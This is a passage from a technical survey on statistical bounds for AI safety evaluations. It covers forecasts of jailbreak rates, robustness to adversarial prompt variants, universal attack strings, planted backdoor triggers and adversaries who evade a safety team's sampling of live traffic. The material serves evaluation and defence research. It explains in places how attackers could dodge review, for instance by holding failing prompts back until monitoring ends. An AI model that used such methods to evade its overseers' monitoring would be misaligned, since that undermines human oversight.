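A few prompts often account for most of the risk, and a large deployment is likely to include riskier prompts than a small test. To estimate how much riskier, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They convert each prompt's elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and assume that, at the high end, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly with that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Under this assumption, −log pₙ falls as a power of n, where pₙ is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds.

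For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the method predicts that it will halve again with each further factor of ten, to 10⁻² for one prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. If the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts fails once in 10,000 tries, the riskiest prompt in a deployment 100 times larger would then fail about once in ten tries. The prediction is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the second measurement had been 10^(−4.5) instead of 10⁻⁴, the final figure would be 3.8% instead of 10%.

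The main experiments asked versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues tested 100 to 1,000 prompts and used the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points.

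A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. For the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 requests, the extreme-value method's forecasts from 1,000 test prompts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

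To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which can be calculated from the model's token probabilities. A model could, however, give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for keywords. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when some prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

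They also tried the method on ordinary use, with 100,000 system prompts that assigned the model various jobs and personalities. They used multiple-choice questions to measure how likely the model was to choose a misaligned action, such as increasing its own power. The average error in the highest probability was 5 percentage points, although these answers may differ from what a model does in practice.

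The forecasts assume that test prompts and deployed prompts come from the same distribution, and that the straight line continues beyond the test data. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts at up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, and suggest that the forecasts could extend to deployments with billions of prompts. They may, but a test of 1,000 prompts can't show whether the line stays straight out to one prompt in a billion. The forecasts also have no confidence level, unlike the rule of three.

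### Measuring very small probabilities

Forecasts of this kind depend on accurate elicitation probabilities, which are hard to measure by sampling when they are tiny. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses this by applying importance weighting to replies instead of prompts. The method steers the model towards harmful replies so that they appear often enough to measure, then weights each harmful reply sampled from the steered model by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure probability.

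The steered model may rarely produce some kinds of harmful reply, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls under-coverage. Suppose the original model produces two kinds of harmful reply, each with a probability of one in a million. The steered model produces the first kind 10% of the time and the second once in 100 million replies. A sample of 10,000 will almost always contain only the first kind, and the estimate will be half the true value. If a sample does include one reply of the second kind, its weight of about 100 pushes the estimate up to about 1%, which is 5,000 times too high. The estimator is unbiased only because these rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

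In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not a steered one. They pause periodically to devote more of the sampling to partial replies that seem likelier to end in the rare event. On safety tasks, they report more efficient and reliable estimates than with direct sampling, for both small and large models. The gain in efficiency presumably depends on how well the method identifies those partial replies.

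## When an adversary chooses the prompt

A failure that occurs once in a billion random prompts may be harmless until someone searches for it. Once attackers have found a failing prompt, they can send it as often as they like, and the failure rate on their requests is 100%. The guarantee an evaluation can give against attackers depends on how much of the prompt they control. Some can type anything, while others can only alter prompts that come from elsewhere, for instance by hiding a sentence in a document that a model will summarise.

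### Altering a sampled prompt

Suppose the adversary may replace each prompt x with any variant from a permitted set U(x), such as all versions with up to three misspelt words. The set includes x itself. The *robust pass rate* is the probability that the model passes every prompt in U(x) for a newly drawn x. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) studies the corresponding failure rate for classifiers, called the robust risk.

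We score a prompt 1 if the model passes all its variants and 0 otherwise. The robust pass rate is the average of these scores, so Hoeffding's bound applies if the model is fixed in advance. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is ±4.3 points however many variants each prompt has. As with repeated replies, testing more variants of each prompt doesn't increase the sample size.

The scores are hard to find out because a prompt can have too many variants to test. If a prompt has 20 words and the adversary may swap each for any of five synonyms, there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ variants. The evaluator instead runs an attack, a search procedure that tries some of them. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) proves that an adversary with fewer options never causes more failures. An attack has fewer options because it tries only some variants, so its results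 give only an upper limit on the robust pass rate. If it finds a failing variant for 120 of 1,000 prompts, the robust pass rate is at most 92.3% at 95% confidence, and it could be zero. If it finds none, this attack would succeed on fewer than 0.3% of new prompts at the same confidence, but a better attack might succeed on all of them.

Testing a few well-chosen variants of a prompt is sometimes enough to certify that a model is robust. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) uses *witness sets* to identify cases where finitely many queries are enough for an outside certifier who can only query the model. For example, suppose a model passes every prompt on one side of a straight line and fails every prompt on the other, and the adversary can move a prompt anywhere within a square. If the model passes the four corners, it passes the whole square. But the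 certifier must already know that the boundary is straight, because four queries can't establish that.

### How variants raise the capacity of a class

A developer who picks the model with the best robust pass rate on the sampled prompts needs a guarantee that holds for all the candidates, so capacity matters again. Here we count *robust patterns*, in which a model fails a prompt if it fails any variant of that prompt. A class that produces very few ordinary patterns can produce every possible robust pattern.

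Montasser and colleagues show this with a construction that we illustrate with ten prompts whose variants don't overlap. There are 1,024 ways to choose which of the ten a model should fail. For each choice, we build a model that fails one variant of each chosen prompt and passes everything else, making sure that no two models fail the same variant. This takes 512 variants of each prompt, besides the prompt itself. If one model fails two variants, no other model fails either of them, so the class can't shatter any pair and its VC dimension is 1. Yet its robust patterns shatter all ten original prompts. The same construction works for any number of prompts.

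Cullina and colleagues give an example in which each model fails on exactly one prompt. The prompts are points on a grid, and the adversary can move each coordinate by at most one step. In two dimensions, the model that fails only at (0, 1) robustly fails the prompt (−1, 1), because the adversary can move that prompt to (0, 1). It robustly passes (1, −1), which is two steps from (0, 1) in the second coordinate. On a grid with D coordinates, the patterns of robust passes and failures shatter D prompts of this kind, although the ordinary VC dimension is still 1.

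They call the VC dimension of the robust patterns the *adversarial VC dimension*, and show that it can replace d in the usual upper bound on the number of prompts. It isn't always larger than the ordinary VC dimension. If a model fails every prompt on one side of a plane, an adversary who can move prompts a limited distance only shifts the plane, so half-spaces keep their VC dimension of D + 1. The dimension can also be smaller. If the adversary can change a prompt's length at will but not its severity, it can make every prompt fail under any half-plane that depends on length, and the dimension of half-planes drops from 3 to 2.

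The error margin widens less when the adversary has fewer variants to choose from. With k variants per prompt, the ordinary verdicts on 2nk variants determine the robust pattern on 2n prompts, so there are at most Π(2nk) robust patterns. For a class with d = 10 and 10,000 prompts, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality gives ±27 points without an adversary, ±35 points with 1,000 variants per prompt, and ±60 points with the 3.7 × 10¹⁵ synonym swaps.

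Without such a limit, a developer may be unable to choose well however many prompts they have. Montasser and colleagues prove this by taking their construction on 3,000 prompts and keeping only the models that robustly fail exactly 1,000 of them. Deployment uses 2,000 of the 3,000 prompts, but the developer doesn't know which. Some model in the class passes every variant of all 2,000. The developer sees 1,000 random draws from the 2,000 and has to pick a model from the class. They can find one that passes every prompt they saw, but it must fail 1,000 of the prompts they didn't see, and they can only guess which of those are in use. For some choice of the 2,000, the selected model's robust failure rate is above 12.5% with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues then join such classes for every sample size into one class, still with a VC dimension of at most 1, for which no number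 of prompts is enough.

This holds only for developers who must pick a member of the class. No two of the models on the 3,000 prompts fail on the same variant, so a majority vote of any three of them never fails. Montasser and colleagues prove that suitable majority votes work for every class with finite VC dimension d, whatever variants the adversary can use. If some member of the class is perfectly robust, the number of prompts needed is of order d × d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors, where d* is the VC dimension after prompts and models swap roles. For half-spaces d* is proportional to d, but for some classes it is exponential in d. The theorem does not limit the computation needed. The vote combines models that each fit a small subset of the data robustly, and the method may have to consider a huge number of subsets.

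### One attack for every prompt

Some strings break a model's safeguards when attached to almost any request. Emde, Paren and colleagues point out in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) that these strings are especially dangerous because attackers can share them.

With any one string attached, the model's failure rate is an average over prompts. An attacker tries many strings on a sample of prompts and keeps the best, so the union bound has to cover all the possible strings, just as it covered the possible system prompts when a developer chose among them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 10,000 sampled prompts and 95% confidence, the margin for all 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens at once is ±11 points. Nobody could run 10¹⁰⁰ strings, so the bound can't show that no string works well, but it can be applied to a string that a search has found. If an attacker tunes a 20-token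 string until it breaks 60% of the 10,000 sampled prompts, it will break at least 49% of new prompts from the same distribution, however the attacker searched. An evaluator can also run every string on a list of 1,000 published ones, with a margin of ±2.3 points, but the result doesn't cover strings published later.

An attacker who can tailor the string to each prompt does at least as well as one who must use the same string for every prompt, and often better. Suppose one string breaks half of all prompts and another breaks the other half. Each string succeeds on 50% of prompts, but an attacker who chooses between them for each prompt always succeeds. Yet this stronger attacker's success rate against a fixed model is easier to bound, because each prompt has a single robust score and we don't need to count strings. The number of strings matters only when someone selects one string after looking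 at the whole sample.

### When any prompt is allowed

An adversary who can type anything needs only one failing prompt. So the evaluator would like to know how many failing prompts exist, and ideally to confirm that there are none. Wu and colleagues prove that testing can't answer this question in general, even for very simple models.

Suppose there are N possible prompts and the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. The evaluator sends T prompts, and may use earlier replies to choose later prompts, then estimates how many of the N prompts fail. If T × (2M + 1) is at most N/4, no method can guarantee, for every model, at least a 2/3 chance that the estimate is within M of the true number. The proof uses a perfect model and a family of slightly imperfect ones.

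1. Number the prompts and let W = 2M + 1. Flip a coin. On heads, the evaluator gets a model that passes everything. On tails, they get one that fails W consecutive prompts, starting at a random place, and passes the rest.
2. Consider an evaluator who follows a fixed rule. As long as every reply passes, this rule leads to the same T prompts whichever model they have.
3. Each of these prompts lies in at most W of the N − W + 1 possible runs of failures. The chance that any of them hits the run is at most TW/(N − W + 1). This is below 1/3, because TW and W are both at most N/4.
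4. If they all miss, the evaluator sees T passes, as with the perfect model, and has to give the same estimate. An estimate of M or less is wrong for the model with 2M + 1 failures, and a higher one is wrong for the perfect model.
5. A high estimate is therefore wrong with probability 1/2, and a low one with probability more than 1/2 × 2/3. Either way, the evaluator errs more than a third of the time.
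6. An evaluator who makes random choices is following a random mixture of fixed rules, so the same average applies. Some model must therefore mislead them with probability above 1/3.

With 2⁴⁰ prompts (about 1.1 trillion) and M = 1,000, the condition allows T to be as high as 137 million. That many queries aren't enough to reliably distinguish a model that fails on no prompts from one that fails on 2,001.

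Assuming the model is simple doesn't help. To fail on a run of prompts, a model only has to compare the prompt's number with two constants, which takes fewer than a hundred logic gates for 40-bit prompts. Anyone who could read those constants would find the failures at once, while 137 million queries may miss them. Choosing queries more cleverly doesn't help much either. An evaluator who knew that any failures would form a run of 2,001 could send every 2,001st prompt and be certain to find the run, but this would take 549 million queries, about four times the number in the theorem.

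All this hardly changes the average failure rate. A model with 2,001 failures among 1.1 trillion prompts has a failure rate below two in a billion. If 137 million random prompts all passed, the rule of three would limit the failure rate to about 22 in a billion, which still allows roughly 24,000 failing prompts. This bound is correct, but it's nearly useless to someone worried about an attacker who already knows a failing prompt.

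Attackers who can only send prompts and read replies have to search for these prompts just as the evaluator does. Guessing at random, they would need 549 million tries on average to find one of the 2,001. This is somewhat reassuring if the evaluator can search more than all the attackers combined. But attackers can share what they find, known failures may suggest where to look for others, and attackers with access to the model's weights can use them to guide their search.

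An adversary who planted a failure doesn't need to search for it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen input, the *trigger*, while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. The defender tries to recognise the trigger. If computing time is unlimited, whether the defender can do this essentially depends on the VC dimension of the class of possible functions. When the VC dimension is small enough, the function's outputs elsewhere reveal what its output on the trigger should have been. If computing time is limited, there are classes for which the defender cannot reliably recognise the trigger. The paper shows this for polynomial-size circuits by using indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of hiding how a program works. Having a model's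 code is therefore not always enough to find a planted failure.

### Agarwal's argument against certificates

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues for a much broader conclusion, that no verifier can be sound (never certifying a misaligned model), complete (never rejecting an aligned one) and fast all at once when it must declare a model aligned or unaligned over an unlimited set of inputs. Part of the argument concerns computation, and the other part, the "statistical barrier", concerns finite testing and is directly relevant to evaluations.

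Agarwal illustrates the barrier with threshold models. Inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and a model with threshold θ answers 1 to every input above θ and 0 to the rest. A model counts as aligned if its θ is at most 0.05, so a model with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not. These two models differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. Agarwal places all the queries outside that range and concludes that no finite verifier can tell the two models apart.

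But the verifier chooses the queries and knows the limit is 0.05. A single query at 0.05 distinguishes the two models, since the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The same query gives the right verdict for any threshold except exactly 0.05.

A later result in the paper has a similar weakness. The claim is that n queries always leave an interval of aligned models, at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, that a sound verifier must reject. But the proof fixes the queries before placing the alignment limit, θ, in the middle of the widest gap between them. A verifier who knows θ would query there. One who doesn't can still locate θ to within 1/512 with nine queries by choosing each after seeing the last answer, whereas nine evenly spaced queries leave gaps of 1/10.

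The general proof assumes that, for any finite set of inputs, two models exist that agree on the whole set but have different alignment scores. It then concludes that one is aligned and the other misaligned, which doesn't follow because both scores could be above the bar. A stronger assumption would fix this step. More seriously, the proof assumes the verifier sees only the replies to its queries, but the paper defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the model itself. In the threshold example, such a verifier could read θ directly.

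The remaining claim is about black-box testing, and Wu and colleagues prove it with explicit numbers for a class of very simple models. Only the computational part applies to verifiers that read the weights. Checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no method can be fast for every network unless P = NP. The problem is undecidable for systems that can run arbitrary programs, but Agarwal notes that this result doesn't cover deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite precision. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out certifying a particular network.

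### Structure that restores guarantees

Wu and colleagues' proof works because the model's failures can be confined to a small set of prompts. They point out that this is impossible in some classes. Suppose each prompt has 40 yes-or-no features, and a model fails whenever an odd number of the features in some subset are present (a *parity function*). If the subset is empty, the model never fails. Otherwise it fails on exactly half of all prompts, so 20 random prompts would include at least one failure with a probability of more than 99.9999%. An evaluator can also find out for certain whether the model ever fails by using 40 queries, each with a different single feature present.

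The table gives the number of queries needed to be certain that a model fails on none of 2⁴⁰ prompts, under various assumptions about where failures can occur.

| What the evaluator knows about any failures | VC dimension | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2⁴⁰ | 1.1 trillion |
| They form a run of at least 2,001 prompts | 2 | 549 million |
| They are all the prompts above some severity | 1 | 1 |
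| They follow a parity function | 40 | 40 |

Parities have a VC dimension 20 times that of runs but are far easier to certify. The difficulty here depends on whether the class contains a model with only a few failures. No one has shown that language models' failures have a structure like parity, and an evaluator would need a reason beyond the test results to assume it.

Smoothness is a more natural assumption. If D scores between 0 and 1 describe each prompt, we can assume that a model's safety score differs between two prompts by no more than the largest difference in any of their D scores. The model passes a prompt if its safety score is at or above a pass mark. We can then divide the space of D scores into cells with sides of 0.2 and test the centre of each. If the safety score at every centre is at least 0.1 above the pass mark, the model passes every possible prompt. This takes 25 tests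 for two scores, 9.8 million for ten and about 95 trillion for twenty. The assumption also fits text poorly, since inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a request.

A verifier with access to the weights can sometimes prove how far a network's output can vary. *Interval bound propagation* does this by using the range of possible values at each layer to calculate a range for the next, ending with a guaranteed range for the output. Agarwal tried it on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to give an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. The method proved this for a box covering 49% of the square but not for larger boxes. For the whole square, it could only guarantee an output of at least 0.0002. Either the network's output falls below 0.5 somewhere in the square, or the computed ranges are too wide to prove that it doesn't.

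Developers can also build a guarantee into the system around the model. Emde and colleagues do this for chatbots that should stick to one subject, such as health advice. They train a small *guide model* only on text about that subject, and it never receives the user's prompt. The main model generates a reply, and the system rejects it and tries again if the reply's probability under the main model is more than 2^(kN) times its probability under the guide, where N is the reply's length in tokens and k is a setting. After R rejections, the system declines to answer.

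An attack that makes the main model keener to give an off-topic reply also makes the system more likely to reject it. On each try, the system returns a given reply with probability at most 2^(kN) times its probability under the guide. For every possible prompt, the total over R tries is therefore at most

R × 2^(kN) × (probability of the reply under the guide)

If each token in a 20-token reply has a probability of about one in a thousand under the guide, then with k = 5 and R = 1, no prompt can produce that reply with a probability above about 10⁻³⁰. The evaluator can establish this without any test prompts.

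This limit applies to only one exact wording, and an off-topic answer can be worded in an enormous number of ways. To keep the total for all 20-token versions below one in a billion, the guide would have to give them a combined probability below about 10⁻³⁹. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a bound on the total is impractical and instead check individual replies from a finite collection. The method also can't stop a harmful reply that is on topic.

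### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee that holds for any change in the inputs must either assume some structure or let the system decline to answer some inputs. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues found a way to do the second for classifiers, such as a filter that labels requests harmful or harmless.

The developer trains the filter on n labelled requests from ordinary traffic. Then n new requests arrive, and an adversary who knows everything about the filter replaces any number of them with anything they choose. The developer sees the resulting requests without labels and decides which to reject as unfamiliar. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm for this decision, *Rejectron*, works as follows.

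1. Train a filter h that labels every training request correctly.
2. Look for another filter in the class that agrees with h on all the training requests but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new requests not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every request on which the two disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the new requests, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. If the class contains the correct labelling rule, then when the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the new requests it still labels. If h were wrong on more, the correct rule would itself be a filter of the kind step 2 looks for.

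The algorithm also never rejects a training request. Unaltered new requests come from the same distribution, so a uniform convergence argument over all the rejection rules it might produce shows that it seldom rejects them either. With probability at least 1 − δ, the filter's errors and its rejections of unaltered requests are each at most the following share of the n new requests, where d is the VC dimension of the class:

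√((2d/n) × log₂(2n)) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

For d = 10 and 95% confidence, this is 17% with 10,000 requests and 2.0% with a million. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the dependence on √(d/n) is unavoidable, so security against arbitrary inputs requires many more examples than ordinary learning, where the error shrinks roughly as d/n.

Rejectron must have the new requests before it decides which to reject. If the developer fixed the rejection rule in advance, an attacker could find one request that the filter accepts and mislabels, and send it a million times. Rejectron can detect that many new requests fall where the training data don't determine the label.

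The method can reject any number of the attacker's own requests, and it may also reject more requests from ordinary users with new interests. The density ratio limits rejections just as it limits failures, so a rejection rate of 2% on training traffic could become 20% if requests are up to ten times as likely in deployment as in training. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where the people it would reject are those missing from the training data, and give the example of software that misjudges dark-skinned faces. The guarantee also weakens if no filter in the class is perfect. If the best one has an error rate of η, errors and rejections together can't in general be brought below the order of √η.

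Step 2 may also take too long to compute. For half-spaces, *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an efficient method that makes no assumptions about either distribution. However, the learner must be able to ask for the labels of points it chooses before the test requests arrive.

Many filters must decide on each request as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes a version of this problem in which an adversary inserts requests into a stream of ordinary ones. The filter is penalised for every wrong label and for each abstention on an ordinary request, but not for abstentions on inserted ones. It is never told which requests were inserted.

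*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for developers who know the distribution of ordinary requests. The filter tracks all the labelling rules that fit the labels seen so far, and measures the uncertainty they leave by how likely they are to shatter small random sets of ordinary requests. If both labels for a new request would leave a lot of uncertainty, the filter abstains. Otherwise it chooses the label that would leave more. A wrong choice then removes at least a quarter of the uncertainty, which limits the number of mistakes. For d = 10 and a million requests, the filter makes at most 480 mistakes, whatever the adversary inserts, and abstains on at most two ordinary requests on average.

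Not knowing the distribution makes the problem much harder. If the adversary must plan every insertion in advance, the best balance for T requests is on the order of √(dT) mistakes and as many abstentions on ordinary requests. In the same example, that is about 3,200 of each, up to a constant factor. Blanchard and colleagues prove that some classes allow nothing better. They also get essentially the same guarantee when the filter never learns the correct labels of requests it abstained on, as would happen if nobody reviewed rejected requests.

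## When the adversary reacts to the evaluator's sampling

Many evaluators review live traffic instead of writing prompts. A safety team might keep a random 1% of the requests sent to a chatbot and judge only those. If the team draws its sample from a finished log, the usual bounds apply. But an attacker who gets a warning after only some requests can work out which ones the team reviewed and choose the next request accordingly. A red team can do the same if it keeps adding to a log after learning which entries the evaluator picked. In both cases, the requests depend on the sample that is supposed to represent them.

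Woodruff and Zhou (2026) point out in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* that ordinary users create the same dependence without malice when they refine their requests in response to a system's earlier outputs.

### The sampling game

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, describe the problem as a game with n rounds. In each round:

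1. The adversary submits a request, which may depend on everything that has happened so far.
2. The evaluator decides at random whether to keep it.
3. The adversary sees the decision.

After the last round, we compare the share of kept requests that each model in a class fails with the share of the whole stream that it fails. The sample represents the stream to within ε if these two shares differ by at most ε for every model in the class.

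The evaluator can use *Bernoulli sampling*, which keeps each request independently with the same probability p, or *reservoir sampling*, which maintains a sample of fixed size k. Reservoir sampling keeps the first k requests, then keeps the ith request with probability k/i. Each newly kept request replaces a random one in the sample.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's attack uses severity thresholds. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 1. The adversary starts with a request of severity 0.5. If the evaluator keeps it, the adversary moves to the upper half of the range, and otherwise to the lower half. The adversary then sends a request from the middle of the new range and repeats the process. Every new request is therefore more severe than all the kept ones and less severe than all the skipped ones.

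With 10,000 requests and p = 1%, the evaluator samples the 100 or so mildest requests in the stream. A model with a severity threshold just above them passes the whole sample but fails about 99% of the stream. This happens even though thresholds have a VC dimension of only 1. If the 10,000 requests had been fixed in advance, 100 random draws would have estimated every threshold's failure share to within 13.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reservoir sampling hardly helps. A reservoir of 100 holds about 560 different requests over the course of the stream. These are the mildest requests, and the final sample comes entirely from them.

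The attack needs extremely fine differences in severity. Halving the range 10,000 times takes 2^10,000 levels, and Ben-Eliezer and Yogev call this version "theoretical only". They also give a version for low sampling rates that needs fewer levels. It splits the range unevenly so that the common outcome, a skipped request, uses up very little of it. In our example, this takes about 10^243 levels in a typical run. Texts of 52 tokens could supply that many different requests, but no real severity score is anywhere near that precise. On a score with 1,000 levels, the adversary would have no levels left to use after roughly a hundred requests.

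### One model fixed in advance

The attack always misrepresents some threshold, but the evaluator's random choices determine which one, so nobody could have named it beforehand. For a single model fixed in advance, Bernoulli sampling gives a good estimate of the failure share whatever the adversary does. To see why, we keep track of the error

Z = (failures kept so far)/(np) − (failures so far)/n

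where n is the total number of rounds. At the end, the first term is the evaluator's estimate and the second is the true share of failures in the stream.

If the next request is a pass, Z stays the same. If it is a failure, Z rises by (1 − p)/(np) with probability p and falls by 1/n with probability 1 − p, so the average change is zero. The adversary decides whether the next request is a failure, but cannot influence the coin flip that decides whether the evaluator keeps it. Z is therefore a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value.

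Hoeffding's argument extends to martingales, but it would use the largest possible step, and a kept failure can move Z by almost 1/(np). Because such steps are rare, a bound based on variance works much better. The variances of the n steps add up to at most 1/(np), which gives

P(|Z| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−ε²np/(2 + 2ε/3))

With a million requests and p = 1%, the margin is ±2.7 points at 95% confidence, about twice Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 independent prompts. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev use a different martingale to prove that a reservoir of 10,000 achieves the same margin.

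The rule of three also still holds. If the evaluator samples 1% of requests and the stream contains at least 299 failures, the probability that the evaluator skips the first 299 is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. An evaluator who finds no failures in the sample can therefore be 95% confident that the stream contained at most 298, however the adversary chose the requests. In a stream of a million requests, that is a failure rate below 0.03%.

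The evaluator has to choose which requests to sample at random and keep that choice hidden from the adversary. If the evaluator keeps every hundredth request, the adversary can make every hundredth request harmless. Sampling whole accounts has a similar weakness if the adversary can tell which accounts are under review and use the others.

These results describe only the stream that the evaluator sampled from. If the prompts were independent draws from a fixed distribution, we could also draw conclusions about the next prompt, but here there is no such distribution. An attacker who knows a failing prompt can hold it back during the review and send it a million times afterwards. Even during the review, an attacker who sends failing prompts until the evaluator keeps one will first get an average of 99 through unsampled.

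To cover several models at once, we can use the union bound as before. For a list of M models, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's bound requires a reservoir of

k ≥ 2·(ln M + ln(2/δ))/ε²

For the 1,001 thresholds on a severity score with 1,000 levels, this is about 8,500 requests for a margin of ±5 points at 95% confidence, regardless of the stream's length. An evaluator who wants the reservoir to represent the stream at every moment, not only at the end, needs somewhat more requests, but the extra number grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the stream's length.

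### The Littlestone dimension

The union bound over models gives no bound for an infinite class, and counting patterns no longer works as it did for independent prompts. The classical proof of uniform convergence fixes all the prompts and varies only the coin flips. In the sampling game, different coin flips lead to different prompts, so there is no single set of prompts on which to count patterns.

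We need a measure of capacity that allows later prompts to depend on earlier verdicts. Nick Littlestone introduced one in 1988, for a problem in which a learner predicts verdicts one at a time. It uses binary trees with a prompt at each branching point, where one branch means that the model fails the prompt and the other that it passes. A tree is complete if every path from top to bottom has the same number of prompts. A class *shatters* the tree if, for every path, some behaviour in the class gives exactly the verdicts along it. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of prompts on each path of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters.

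This tree uses seven prompts, numbered from mildest to most severe. Left branches are fails and right branches are passes.

```
                    4
              /           \
          2                   6
        /   \               /   \
      1       3           5       7
     / \     / \         / \     / \
    0   1   2   3       4   5   6   7
```

The bottom row gives the number of prompts that the matching threshold model passes. For example, a model that fails prompt 4, passes prompt 2 and fails prompt 3 must pass exactly the two mildest prompts. Every path has a matching threshold, so the dimension is at least 3. It can't be higher, because a tree of depth 4 has 16 paths, each of which needs a different threshold, and there are only eight thresholds.

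The Littlestone dimension of a finite class is at most log₂ of its size. For thresholds on N prompts of different severities, it is log₂(N + 1), rounded down, because the best tree always tests the middle of the remaining range. If severity is continuous, there is always another value between any two, so the tree can continue forever and the dimension is infinite.

Dogariu and Yu (2023) observe in *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* that the Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension. If a class shatters a set of d prompts, it also shatters a tree of depth d with those prompts in the same order on every path. But the Littlestone dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension.

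| Model class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on 1,000 prompts of different severities | 1 | 9 |
| Thresholds on a continuous severity score | 1 | infinite |
| Half-planes on two continuous scores | 3 | infinite |
| Exactly one failure among all possible prompts | 1 | 1 |
| At most ten failures among all possible prompts | 10 | 10 |

*Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (2026) uses the class in the fourth row as its example of Littlestone dimension 1. Each model in this class fails at most one distinct prompt, so once it fails one, all its other verdicts are known and the tree can't branch again. An adaptive adversary therefore gains almost nothing from this class, even though it is nearly the same as the one that made teaching sets so large.

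### Uniform convergence against an adaptive adversary

Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, proved that random sampling can represent an adversary's stream for every model in a class at once exactly when the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. If that dimension is d, the evaluator needs to keep on the order of

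(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

requests, however long the stream is. Both Bernoulli and reservoir sampling achieve this. As *The unstable formula theorem revisited via algorithms* (2022) notes, the formula is the same as the classical one for independent prompts, with the Littlestone dimension in place of the VC dimension.

A finite dimension is necessary because an adversary can use a shattered tree to choose its prompts. It submits the prompt at the top, takes the pass branch if the evaluator keeps that prompt and the fail branch if not, and repeats this down the tree. Some behaviour in the class matches the whole path, so it passes every kept prompt and fails every skipped one. This attack works against any sampling method, random or not, and Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's attack on thresholds is a special case. If d is 10,000 and the evaluator keeps 100 of 10,000 prompts, the behaviour passes every prompt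 in the sample but fails 99% of the stream.

The proof that a finite dimension is enough starts from Littlestone's method for predicting verdicts.

1. Keep a list of all the behaviours that match the verdicts so far. When a new request arrives, split the list into behaviours that pass it and behaviours that fail it, and predict the verdict of the group with the higher Littlestone dimension.
2. The two groups can't both have the same dimension as the whole list, since joining their trees under the new request would give a deeper tree. Every wrong prediction therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, and there are at most d wrong predictions on any stream.
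3. So for any stream and any behaviour in the class, we can reproduce the behaviour's verdicts by running this method and reversing its prediction in at most d rounds. Each choice of rounds to reverse gives one rule for assigning verdicts. For n requests there are C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) rules, the same sum as in the Sauer–Shelah lemma.
4. A rule's verdict on a request depends only on the requests up to that point, so it is settled before the evaluator flips the coin. The martingale argument needs nothing more than this. It holds for each rule, and a union bound covers all of them.

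Shai Ben-David, Dávid Pál and Shai Shalev-Shwartz introduced this way of counting in 2009. For d = 10, a million requests and a reservoir of 10,000, there are about 2.8 × 10⁵³ rules, which already gives a usable margin of ±16 points for every behaviour in the class at 95% confidence.

This margin still depends on the length of the stream. Alon and colleagues remove that dependence with an imaginary second sample of k requests, which the adversary knows nothing about. They then tell the adversary which 2k rounds the two samples will use, but not which rounds belong to which sample. This can only help the adversary, and it reduces the game to 2k rounds in which a coin flip determines which sample each request joins.

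A logarithmic factor remains. The classical way to remove it is chaining, which needs a small set of rules that approximates every behaviour. Alon and colleagues couldn't establish whether a small enough set always exists, so they removed the factor using a probability distribution over rules instead. A rule drawn at random from this distribution has a reasonable chance of nearly matching any given behaviour.

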